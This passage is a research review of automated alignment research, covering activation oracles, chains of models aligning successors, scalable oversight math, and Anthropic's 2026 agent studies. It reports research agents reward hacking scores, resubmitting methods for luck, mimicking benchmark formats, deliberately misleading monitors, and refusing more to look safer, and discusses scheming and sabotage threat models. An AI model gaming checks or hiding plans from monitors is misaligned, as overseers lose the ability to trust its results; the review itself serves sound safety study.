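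Each oracle started as a copy of the model it was explaining, so the improvement did not come from a more capable explainer. More varied training did help. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and test, the oracle did best when it had trained on all the types of example. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models have "privileged access" to their own internals, which gives them an advantage in learning to explain themselves, and that models that can't explain themselves faithfully at first can learn to. If this holds up more widely, the best explainer for a new model may be a specially trained copy of it rather than the most capable general assistant, although the copy might share any hidden goals the model has.

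Researchers are already asking oracles safety questions. One concern is that a model may behave well only because it thinks it is being tested, without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment. The researchers take activations from three depths in the model and ask the question with the two options in both orders, in case the oracle tends to pick the later one.

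A wrong answer to such a question could have serious consequences, and oracles give little warning of their errors. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model* (2026), oracles answer in plain text that doesn't show how certain they are, and they frequently answer even when their confidence is low. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines cases where a fine-tuned oracle doesn't mention a concept that the activations contain. An auditor who asks about deception therefore can't rule it out just because the oracle reports nothing suspicious.

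### Harder explanations or only more of them

In OpenAI's tests, explanation scores fell steeply as the subject model grew. In a 2023 online discussion of the work, one commenter expected GPT-6 to explain all of its own neurons with scores above 0.5. Another replied that the task might be impossible for any explainer, because so many neurons are polysemantic.

The more optimistic side argued that an explainer only has to be capable enough to understand one small part at a time. Larger models have more parts, but each part need not be more complicated. If every neuron carried out one simple operation on two neurons in the layer below, a neuron in layer 32 would have a very complicated relationship to the original text, but it would be easy to describe to someone who already understood layer 31.

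The sceptics thought a more intelligent model would probably use more sophisticated methods, which would take a correspondingly more intelligent explainer to analyse. In their view, an explainer might understand every piece and still miss how the pieces fit together.

The drop in scores is inconclusive because OpenAI's method described each neuron in terms of the original text, without first explaining the layers below. Even the optimists' hypothetical network would have become harder to explain in later layers under this method. Paulo and colleagues similarly argue that explaining when a feature is active requires approximating all the computation that leads up to it, which may be very difficult in a highly capable model. The feature's effect on the output might still be simple to describe.

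Other evidence is mixed. Paulo and colleagues got good scores for features of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which are five to six times the size of GPT-2 XL. This suggests that larger models can be explained reasonably well with a better choice of unit. In EleutherAI's earlier tests, though, features from a Llama model scored lower than features from GPT-2. EleutherAI suggested that the Llama autoencoder might have had too few features for the model's size, or that the features might need more complex explanations. A large study of image-recognition models, in which people judged single units, found no practically relevant difference between larger and smaller models.

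If larger models only need more explanations, the main problem is cost. Paulo and colleagues estimate that models with 70 billion to 405 billion parameters could have hundreds of millions or even billions of features to explain. At EleutherAI's prices from July 2024, explaining a million features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $3,400, and quickly checking the explanations cost another $2,540. Explaining and checking a billion features would have cost about $6 million, which a large AI developer could afford.

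If larger models are harder to explain, spending more money on the same explainers won't be enough. The explainers will have to improve along with the models they explain. The gains measured so far are small for that purpose. Using an explainer almost nine times larger raised the median fuzzing score by 0.06.

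## How each model would help align the next

Better explanations are a small part of a larger plan in which each new model helps align its successor. Bowkis and colleagues set out this plan as a procedure to look for ways it could fail. They call the models Agent 0, Agent 1, Agent 2 and so on, each more capable than the last.

### One round of the procedure

Human researchers run many copies of the current model, Agent N, to develop and test ways of aligning Agent N+1. They gather evidence from honesty tests, measurements inside the model and experiments on weaker models. They combine this evidence into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps study Agent N+2.

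| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Copies of Agent N, human researchers, computing power | Alignment methods and test results | Agent N isn't sabotaging the work, and the problem is within its reach |
| Training | The methods and an untrained successor | A candidate Agent N+1 | Methods found on weaker models also work on a stronger one |
| Assessment | All the evidence about the candidate | A probability that it isn't scheming | The probability is accurate |
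| Deployment | The candidate and its assessment | The next researcher | The developer holds back a candidate that fails |

When assessing Agent N+1, the developer also needs to know whether people will be able to judge its future research well enough to assess Agent N+2, because even an honest model could produce work that nobody can check.

A model that occasionally cheats on a test could still pass the assessment, because such cheating does not count as scheming. Its developer would then be doing research with a model that sometimes cuts corners.

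Bowkis and colleagues describe three ways a round can fail. Agent N may be scheming and sabotage the research. The copies and their human colleagues may find no method that works, in which case the developer at least knows this and can stop. Or the evidence may look convincing but contain unnoticed errors, so the developer confidently deploys a misaligned model.

Some problems may also be invisible until the successor exists. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) notes that a failure can be new in the stronger model, or so minor in the weaker one that nobody had built a test for it. It proposes training a model to predict the next generation's failures, using earlier generations for practice.

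Besides doing research, Agent N could work directly on aligning Agent N+1. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes experimental and conceptual research from "direct alignment work", which means making a particular AI more aligned, for example by supplying its training data. He points out that a subtly misaligned worker could do more damage in some of these kinds of work than in others. Someone has to believe a misleading experiment before it affects Agent N+1, whereas bad training data can affect it directly. Anthropic has already had a weaker Claude model work on aligning a stronger one.

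### Trusting the first model and its successors

No earlier agent can help check Agent 0, so people have to establish for themselves that it isn't scheming. In 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming. If models capable of expert-level alignment research arrived soon, he expected them to resemble those models, in which case they might not scheme either. Developers might also be able to divide the research into limited, short-term tasks, which would not require a model with long-term goals of its own.

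Carlsmith has also met people who believe that any AI able to do science at the level of top experts would scheme by default. One argument is that such an AI would have to plan toward long-term goals and understand its own situation. Carlsmith doesn't try to settle the matter, but he notes that the view implies strong predictions about how much science non-scheming models will be able to do.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (writing as evhub, 2025) thought most language models of the time were "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones, as he explained in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. These views are compatible because an aligned Agent 0 is only the first model in the chain.

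Ordinary product releases give some idea of whether successors tend to be safer. According to *Alignment is not solved*, Anthropic's behavioural audits found Claude Sonnet 4.5 much better aligned than the Claude models released four months earlier, and Claude Opus 4.5 better still. Leike calls these audits very imperfect but the best measure available. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) found more mixed results when it tested older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The newer model broke the rules less often in five families and more often in four, with the rate rising by about 15 percentage points in the GPT family and 23 in the Grok family. Developers did not make these models by the procedure that Bowkis and colleagues describe, but the results are a good reason to assess every successor afresh.

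A developer that suspects its model of scheming might still be able to use it. Carlsmith suggests giving such a model only work that people can check very thoroughly, while blocking its chances to escape or manipulate anyone. The developer would also need a way to stop it from holding back its best work. Carlsmith considers this very dangerous, and would use such a model only until the research made it possible to rule out scheming.

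### Leike's case for an alignment MVP

In Leike's 2022 proposal, an alignment MVP only had to be aligned enough to speed up alignment research. He argued that people can currently solve only a tiny share of all problems, and that they may not be able to find a permanent solution to alignment by themselves. An alignment MVP would be easier to build, and it could help with the rest of the problem.

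A model could help align its successor without being more intelligent than the best human researchers, because it can work faster than a person and its developer can run many copies in parallel. Leike asked what the best of 100 alignment ideas from a future language model would look like, and then the best of 1,000,000. This advantage depends on being able to pick out the best idea, and he believed judging an idea is often easier than having one. It also depends on variety, since copies of the same model may produce the same few ideas many times over.

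Leike thought alignment research was mainly short of people, because it had more promising projects than researchers to carry them out. If AI could do the work, an organisation could make progress by spending money on computing power. This would be much faster than hiring, because experts take years to train. Copies of the AI would still compete for computing power with the developer's products and other research, as Leike's team at OpenAI later had to.

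The system would not need to be completely aligned. Leike argued that it could do useful research without acting in the outside world or having access to the open internet, and even while withholding some of what it knew, as long as it sometimes told people something helpful. Occasional help would not be enough, though, if the system had to do most of the research. Restricting its actions and internet access would make it less dangerous than a general-purpose assistant of the same ability.

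People also wouldn't need to come up with fundamentally new ideas, as long as they could recognise a good proposal, perhaps with the help of an AI they trusted. Leike added that if people can't recognise one, they will also have trouble adopting good proposals from human researchers. That is a fair answer to anyone who would rely on people alone because proposals are hard to evaluate. But a human author may be easier to trust, because colleagues usually have good reason to believe that the author is honestly trying to solve the problem.

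He acknowledged that a very similar system might speed up capability research even more, but he doubted that work on an alignment MVP would change the overall pace of AI progress.

Leike gave a newer version of the case in *Alignment is not solved*. He argues that instead of aligning superintelligence directly, people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. They could read and understand its work because it would be in their own field. If people could work out how to align superintelligence, he argues, an automated researcher of human ability could too.

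By then, models were already doing parts of the job. Claude ran behavioural audits and did most of the transcript reading for Anthropic's alignment team. Claude models from Sonnet 3.7 onward had also passed the brainstorming interview the team gives job candidates. He expected the remaining improvements to be gradual, which would let Anthropic adjust its safeguards along the way.

The new version leaves the hardest part of the problem to the automated researcher. Leike accepts that many current methods will stop working in the same way once people can no longer understand what models are doing, and he calls this unsolved. A human-level automated researcher would have to solve it, or at least enough of it to align a better one. Being able to read the human-level researcher's work would help people catch mistakes, but it would not guarantee that the researcher finds an answer.

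### Carlsmith's argument that an MVP is at least as feasible

Carlsmith sets a higher bar for an alignment MVP than Leike did in 2022. It has to do all the intellectual tasks in alignment research, safely, and at least as well as the top human experts. He compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence, one that uses only human labour and one that goes through an alignment MVP. He argues that if the first route can succeed, so can the second:

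1. Building an alignment MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence.
2. So if people can build an aligned superintelligence by themselves, they can build an alignment MVP.
3. If they can build the superintelligence by themselves, they can also build it with an alignment MVP's help.

The first step is true almost by definition, because an aligned superintelligence would itself be an alignment MVP. But anyone who had one would no longer need help with alignment, so the argument is useful in practice only if some weaker system also qualifies and is easier to build. Carlsmith assumes that weaker systems are no harder to align, and he expects an MVP to be much easier because a superintelligence would bring problems of its own. He acknowledges the opposing view that almost all the difficulty lies in getting safe research out of an AI as good as the top experts, in which case building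 an MVP first would save little effort.

The third step relies on the word "safely" in the definition. Safe, expert help should not leave people worse off, apart from the time they spent building the helper. In practice, though, a developer has to decide whether a particular model meets the definition. A developer that mistakes a scheming model for an alignment MVP could do worse than one that used only human labour. The argument compares the two routes assuming that people get an MVP, so it leaves out this risk.

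Carlsmith thinks that even if people can't align a superintelligence on their own, they might be able to build an MVP and then align a superintelligence with its help. This is most plausible if the MVP is somewhat better than the top experts. An MVP that is only faster would shorten the work without making an impossible problem solvable, but it could still lead to success if people alone would have found the answer too late.

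The argument doesn't settle whether either route can succeed. If neither can, the only options Carlsmith sees are never to build superintelligence or to enhance human researchers, for example by running detailed copies of human brains on computers, in the hope that they would keep human values. Automated alignment research could still help by producing evidence that the problem is this hard, which would give developers and governments a reason to hold back.

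### How much of the work people keep

People can use an alignment MVP without handing over control. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in making sure automated alignment research is safe and good. An AI could match top experts at every research task and still be safe partly because people supervise it. In principle, the same could be true of automated researchers much better than any human.

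Bowkis and colleagues describe how the division of labour might shift. Early on, AI agents build test environments, monitor other models and improve methods using measures that people have chosen. People set the direction, interpret the results and put together the safety assessment. Later, agents propose their own measures and lines of research, and assemble more and more of the assessment themselves, perhaps using concepts unfamiliar to people. People then act much like a funding body, deciding what to fund and judging the results.

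Supervision could slow the research down again if the copies had to wait for a person to approve each step. Carlsmith suggests letting the research continue while people evaluate the results, and having them step in only when they find a problem. This works only if they find the problem in time. If the copies produce far more than anyone can read, people may still have the authority to stop the research but little idea when they should.

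In reply to Leike's 2022 proposal, Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, said that using weak AI systems to improve alignment was a significant part of his own optimism. He still thought delegation could fail in many ways. AI systems might become dangerous before they could solve alignment. He thought it more realistic that they would be worse at some parts of the research than at others, so human work would still matter even when AI did most of the research. The AI systems' work might also be very hard to oversee.

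For these reasons, Christiano considered getting good alignment research out of early AI systems about as important as doing the research directly. The two also overlap. If alignment research is the most important task to automate, doing a lot of it is a good way to learn how to automate it. Even so, he thought researchers should spend a significant fraction of their time on automation itself.

### How reliability compounds

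A long chain of handovers can fail even if each one is quite reliable. Suppose each handover succeeds with probability 0.95, independently of the others. Ten in a row then succeed with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. For the whole chain to succeed with probability 0.95, each handover would need a success probability of about 0.995.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, multiply probabilities in the same way. They study chains in which a trusted AI oversees a stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the chances of success at each step, the chance for the whole chain is

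*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

With fewer steps, though, each overseer has to deal with a model that is further ahead of it. Engels and colleagues treat each step as a contest with ratings like those in chess. If the stronger model is rated *d* points above the overseer, the overseer wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

In this second invented example, the overseer has a 400-point advantage when it and the model it oversees are equally capable in general, perhaps because catching bad behaviour is easier than hiding it. The final model is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, and each point of general capability is worth one point in the contest. With *n* equal steps, *d* is 800/*n* − 400.

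| Number of steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.27 |

Four steps work best here. With eight, each step is safer, but not by enough to make up for the extra steps. Small steps help only if the overseer has an advantage at equal capability. Without one, a single step would be best, because each additional step would be another contest that the overseer would probably lose.

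Real handovers would not be independent, and Engels and colleagues warn that links between steps could make errors either build up or shrink. Suppose each of the ten handovers in the example still has an overall 0.95 chance of success. The chance that all ten succeed could be as high as 0.95 if successes tend to go together, perhaps because one method either works on every model or on none. It would be only 0.50 if no two handovers would ever fail together.

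Good assessments would raise the figure. Suppose that 5% of candidate models are misaligned, that the assessment catches 80% of these, and that it never rejects a good candidate. If the developer starts over after each rejection, only about 1% of the models it deploys will be misaligned, and ten handovers will all succeed with probability 0.90. Starting over matters because a developer that keeps adjusting a rejected model until it passes may only hide the problem. Carlsmith takes this worry seriously, but he thinks the danger depends greatly on whether the developer trains the model directly against the test or uses the test only as a final check.

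The chain would be less likely to succeed if the handovers became harder. If the risk of failure rose by one percentage point each time, from 5% at the first handover to 14% at the tenth, the probability of success would be 0.37. Shared blind spots would also lower the probability. Successive models may share much of their training, so Agent N could miss exactly the flaws that Agent N+1 has. A reader's comment on *Alignment is not solved* contrasts this with human science, where separate groups make different mistakes and correct one another.

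Small changes can also build up without anyone intending harm. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeatedly trained small open models to imitate the answers they would have given if shown some harmless extra text, such as a word of praise. Each updated model became the teacher for the next round. The training used 20 harmful requests, all of which the original models had refused or answered safely. On a separate set of 440 unsafe requests, one model's compliance rate rose from 31% to 97%, while its performance on mathematics and following instructions held up.

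The 97% is close to a worst case, because the researchers reported the stage of training at which the models behaved worst. Random harmless requests did not cause the problem in their early trials, although specially selected ones did. Each round was also a single small update to one model, with no safety assessment before the next round. A developer following the procedure could notice the decline at each handover if its tests covered the behaviour that was getting worse.

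## What automated alignment researchers have done in experiments

Using each model to help align the next assumes that a model can do useful alignment research largely on its own. Anthropic tested this in two studies in 2026. In the first, reported in April, agents looked for ways to train a strong model from a weaker model's labels. In the second, reported in August, agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models.

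### Learning from a weaker teacher

Nobody can yet test how well people would supervise AI models more capable than themselves, so researchers use two models as a stand-in. A weak model takes the human supervisor's role and labels examples, making many mistakes, and a strong model learns from those labels. If the strong model copies the weak model, mistakes included, most of its ability goes unused. Researchers call this problem weak-to-strong supervision.

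Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, worked with two small open models. The teacher, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, has about half a billion parameters, and the student, Qwen3-4B-Base, has about four billion. The main task was to read two chatbot answers and pick the better one. The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

Here *W* is the weak teacher's accuracy, *S* is the student's accuracy after learning from the teacher's labels, and *C* is the student's accuracy after learning from correct labels. If *W* is 60% and *C* is 80%, a student with an *S* of 70% has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5. PGR is negative when the student is less accurate than its teacher.

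Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods to compare with the agents. The simplest method trains the student on all the teacher's labels. The second uses only the labels the teacher was confident about. The third draws on what the student could already judge before training, and the fourth trains the student to write criticisms that help the teacher. The best of the four reached a PGR of 0.23, which would be an accuracy of about 65% in the invented example.

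The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an isolated workspace, code for training models, and the researchers' versions of the existing methods. The agents shared findings on a forum and could download each other's code. Their workspaces did not contain the correct labels. To test an idea, an agent sent its predictions to a separate server, which returned the PGR. Nobody told the agents which steps to follow.

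Within five days, the nine agents had worked a combined 800 hours and reached a best PGR of 0.97, or about 79% accuracy in the invented example. The work cost roughly $18,000 in computing and model use, about $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison with people is uneven. Two people working eight hours a day would have worked about 112 hours in a week, a seventh of the agents' total. They were also tuning known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The result shows that a developer can use computing power to make progress on a well-defined alignment problem, as Leike had hoped, but because of these differences it doesn't show that an agent achieves more per hour than a good researcher.

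The 0.97 is probably also somewhat too high. The agents could submit as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect made the test data part of the search. With enough attempts, some methods will score well on the test examples by luck.

### A method the agents found

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, corrects the teacher's labels before the student learns from them. It first prompts the untrained strong model to pick the better answer in each pair, using several wordings and both answer orders, since a model's choice can depend on which answer comes first.

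The method then estimates how much to trust each of the teacher's labels, based on factors such as the teacher's confidence and whether the strong model agrees. Because it has no correct labels to check against, it chooses the error rates that best explain the labels the teacher gave.

Finally it combines the two opinions using Bayes' rule. Suppose the strong model gives answer A a 70% chance of being better, the teacher chooses B, and the teacher is right 60% of the time on examples like this. The probability that A is better is then

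(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61

The student therefore learns from a label that leans towards A, against its teacher's choice. After this training, the student's predictions are better than before, so the method uses them to correct the labels again. It repeats the cycle twice.

A person can follow this reasoning, as well as most of the agents' other methods. A simple one, with a PGR of 0.68, trains the student first on the labels the teacher is surest of and then on all of them. Wen and colleagues found one or two ideas "alien", but understanding and checking the agents' solutions took them far less time than coming up with them would have. This supports the view that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce, at least when scores have already shown which ideas are worth examining. Wen and colleagues expect that agents trained only to get good results will eventually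 produce ideas that are hard to verify.

### Different starting points

Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. The team also ran nine agents without suggestions, and these quickly settled on similar ideas, especially self-training, in which a student learns from its own predictions. Anthropic reports that they still reached almost three times the human PGR, which would be just below 0.7.

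This supports the worry that copies of one model will keep producing the same few ideas. A vague hint prevented this here, but the comparison involved only one team of each kind.

More detailed instructions made the agents perform worse. In early trials, the researchers gave them a fixed sequence of steps, from proposing an idea to analysing the results. Agents without the sequence often ran a small experiment first to test an idea's main assumption, while agents with it went straight to full training. The researchers also tried having Claude write a long list of specific ideas in advance. Many of these sounded principled but didn't work, and agents that committed to them wasted computing power.

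Some critics of automated research say that models lack "research taste", a sense of which ideas are likely to work. Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments may make up for this. That seems reasonable for a task in which each training run took under two hours, but this approach would help much less if each experiment took weeks.

### Transfer to other tasks and to a production model

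The researchers took two of the agents' best methods for chat answers and tried them on judging solutions to maths problems and computer programs. They tuned the settings but did not change the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, where it scored about twice as high as the human-tuned methods. The other reached 0.75 on maths but reduced performance on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's judgement before training, which was much poorer for code than for maths.

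They also tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system and data about which chat answers people find helpful. The best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that the method tested was the one with a PGR of 0.78.

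The researchers blame the strong model's initial opinions, which were too weak on this data to correct many labels. They had asked for each opinion as a single-letter answer, and think that letting the model reason first might have worked better. A quick trial of one method can't rule out that the agents' ideas would help a production model, but the only result at that scale is no measurable gain. The researchers also say that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

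### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found many ways to reward hack, raising the PGR without solving the problem. On the maths task, one noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and used that answer. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some repeated training with different random starting values and kept the highest-scoring result, and some worked out correct labels from how the score changed between submissions.

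None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. When they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, around ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that involved cheating.

Testing on different data is the usual safeguard, but it did not catch all of the agents' shortcuts, because some also worked on the team's second test set of harder maths and coding problems. The team therefore used chat answers for the main experiment, where shortcuts were harder to find, and kept maths and code for checking the finished methods.

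### Ten alignment failures

Weak-to-strong supervision is a stand-in for a future problem, but the August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, dealt with faults that models already have. Anthropic first published it under a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

Three of the ten failures are sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception (lying under pressure) and prompt injection (obeying an instruction hidden in a document the model is processing). The other seven are jailbreaks, power seeking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, the researchers picked a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) with plenty of room to improve.

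A run began with four agents that searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of existing methods. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, each repeating the same loop:

1. The agent reads the survey and the results so far, searches the web, and chooses a method to try.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method and why it should work. It can't change the paper after seeing the results.
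3. Two AI monitors check the code against the rules and against the paper.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, the kind of processor used for training AI.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result for all five agents to see.

The rules forbade agents from using test data or having a larger model, including Claude itself, write the training examples. Without the second restriction, an agent could have improved the small model by training it to imitate Claude. The design also blocked some of the tricks from April. An agent now had to submit a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so it could not change one answer at a time and see how the score changed.

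The method that did best on deception addressed cases where the small model might know, for example, that Canberra is the capital of Australia but go along with a document that says it is Sydney. The agent built pairs of training examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model had to continue from the true statement and correct the false one. Without the true examples, it might have learned to contradict whatever a user gave it.

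### How the August study scored a method

The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks for each failure. A benchmark is a set of test cases with a fixed rule for scoring them. On each benchmark, the researchers measured the fraction of the gap that a method closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They combined these fractions using the geometric mean. For *n* benchmarks with fractions *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, this is

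score = (*c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Fractions of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.08 give an overall score of 0.27, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.36. A method that leaves any benchmark at or below its starting score gets 0 overall. An agent therefore can't succeed by doing very well on one benchmark and neglecting the others.

The winning method for sycophancy closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, but its overall score was only 26%, which implies about 8% on the third. Anthropic reports that the best scores across the ten failures ranged from 26% to 96%.

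A method also had to pass a capability check, because a model can seem safer after training that makes it less useful. The check used 300 questions on academic subjects, 200 maths word problems and 200 tests of whether the model followed precise instructions. A method failed if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these three sets fell entirely below the original model's.

With so few questions, the intervals are wide, and the check would usually miss a drop of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points. The winning methods made instruction-following worse for all ten failures, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. Maths scores fell by 10 points in the model trained against reward hacking. Each drop was small enough to pass, so the check ruled out a collapse in capability but not a noticeable decline. Anthropic's announcement that the fixes worked "without degrading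 capabilities" is therefore too strong.

### Whether the gains held up outside the benchmarks

The researchers hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents. For example, agents working on prompt injection saw scores for simple text tasks, while the hidden test used a model that could operate tools. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

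The team then ran behavioural audits with Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented scenarios and talked to the trained model for one, three or five turns. A second copy graded the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10, where 1 was the safest. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every type of failure and conversation length. The audits are the most independent test, because the researchers had used the hidden benchmarks to choose which of the leading methods to audit.

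Optimizing several benchmarks at once was important for this success. When a team of agents saw the score for only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other, widening the gap by 12%. The researchers repeated this with three teams working on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark, and almost none of the improvement carried over to benchmarks the teams had not seen.

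Past some point, a better score no longer predicted a better audit result. For two failures, the researchers used three-turn conversations to audit methods from different places in the ranking.

| Method | Audit score, deception | Audit score, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle of the ranking | 5.4 | 2.5 |
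| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On both failures, methods from the middle of the ranking did about as well as those at the top, so the agents' efforts to climb from the middle to the top seem to have added little real safety. The researchers suggest that there may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, that the small models may be near their limit, or that the improvement may continue too slowly to show up in four methods per failure.

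The audits also show less improvement on deception than the benchmarks do. The best method closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks, but its audit score moved only about 28% of the way from the untrained model's 7.5 to the safest possible score of 1. For prompt injection, the corresponding figure is about 86%.

### Comparison with 28 researchers

Anthropic also paid 28 people to propose training methods for the same problems. All had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, 2.5 years on average, and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The research team turned the ideas into code and tested them the same way as the agents' methods.

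For all seven failures, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. For three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. For the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average.

The agents could revise their ideas after seeing a result, but the people could not. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, which favours them because the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. Researchers at the leading AI companies might also have had more time, resources and motivation to produce stronger ideas. For these reasons, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* does not treat the result as a direct comparison. It suggests having people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods,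 and people refine what the agents find.

On deception, the human proposals closed 20% of the gap on average, while the agents' best method closed 82%. The difference was much smaller when comparing only the best methods, with Anthropic reporting that the agents' method performed 20% better than the best human proposal. Those two methods were similar, since both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gave without pressure.

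A separate experiment tested whether people could help by setting the direction. The agents started from one of the human ideas in 30 runs and chose their own starting point in another 30, and the two groups of runs did about equally well. Giving each of the five agents a different human idea did not help either. On jailbreaks, this made the team's ideas more varied at first, but the extra variety was gone after about 20 methods.

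This seems to conflict with the April results, where different starting points helped a great deal. But the tasks were different, and every team in August began by surveying the literature, which may already have given it enough ideas to choose from. The agents still mostly settled on one approach. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique already prominent in the literature.

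The researchers tried to counter this by adding an AI judge that rejected ideas it found too predictable. In the audits, the resulting method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary winner, but the one for sycophancy was worse. More original methods can be better, but the agents would not usually have looked for them.

Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model time, while Anthropic paid the human researchers $150 an hour. The $4 excludes the GPUs used for training, and people also had to choose, check and set up the benchmarks.

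### Cheating in the August runs

After each run, AI monitors read the full record of the agents' work, including their written reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In 10, it made training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in 8, it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plans. Some attempts involved more than one of these.

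Only one of the 39 reached the top three in its ranking. It was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked, and it was not among the methods the study reports. So as far as the monitors could detect, cheating does not explain the main results.

The true rate of cheating could be higher, because the monitors relied partly on agents writing down what they were doing. One agent wrote that it would describe its training data as generic so that the reviewer would not see the resemblance to a benchmark. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, though a model that tried harder to avoid detection might not.

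*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduces HackBench, a test of whether research agents can locate reward hacks, and finds that current agents do not do this well enough. Anthropic's monitors had a different task, which was to judge whether an agent had cheated. A developer who plans to have agents check each other's research would need them to be good at both.

### Larger models and a stronger Claude

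Fixing one fault in a model can make another worse. To test for this, the researchers had agents try to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in two larger open models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. Twelve copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent a week on each model. The researchers scored the results with Petri audits instead of benchmarks, because one set of 548 conversations could cover all ten behaviours.

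The researchers took the geometric mean over the behaviours that improved and multiplied it by the share of the ten that did. A method that closes a fifth of the gap on all ten behaviours scores 20%, while one that does so on only five scores 10%. An ordinary geometric mean would have been too strict, since a single behaviour with no improvement would have reduced the score to zero.

The best accepted method scored 22% on the smaller of the two models and 39% on the larger. The average audit grade fell from 6.2 to 4.9 on the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 on the larger. Improving one behaviour rarely made another significantly worse. The main conflict was with helpfulness, because agents found that a model looks safer if it refuses more requests. The researchers had expected this and rejected any method that made a model refuse harmless requests measurably more often. On the smaller model,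 this check accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections, and the highest-scoring rejected method had reached 48%. Without the check, the study would have reported a much larger gain and produced a less useful model.

In these experiments, a strong model improved much weaker ones. The plan for aligning each new model requires a weaker model to align a stronger one, so the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of what models can do, and Opus 4.8 scores 158. The early version had received some alignment training but lacked most of what Anthropic gives its released models.

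Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. It again had to reduce all ten failures at once, without making the model refuse more harmless requests or become more aware that it was being tested. It tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best one closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8.

That set contained about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public data. The alignment stages of published training pipelines for open models use roughly 100 to 1,000 times as many. Tülu 3, for example, used roughly 300,000 pairs of answers, and Llama 2-Chat used over 1.4 million human comparisons. But those pipelines had to shape a model's behaviour much more broadly. Sonnet 5 was working on ten particular failures, and the researchers measured only those.

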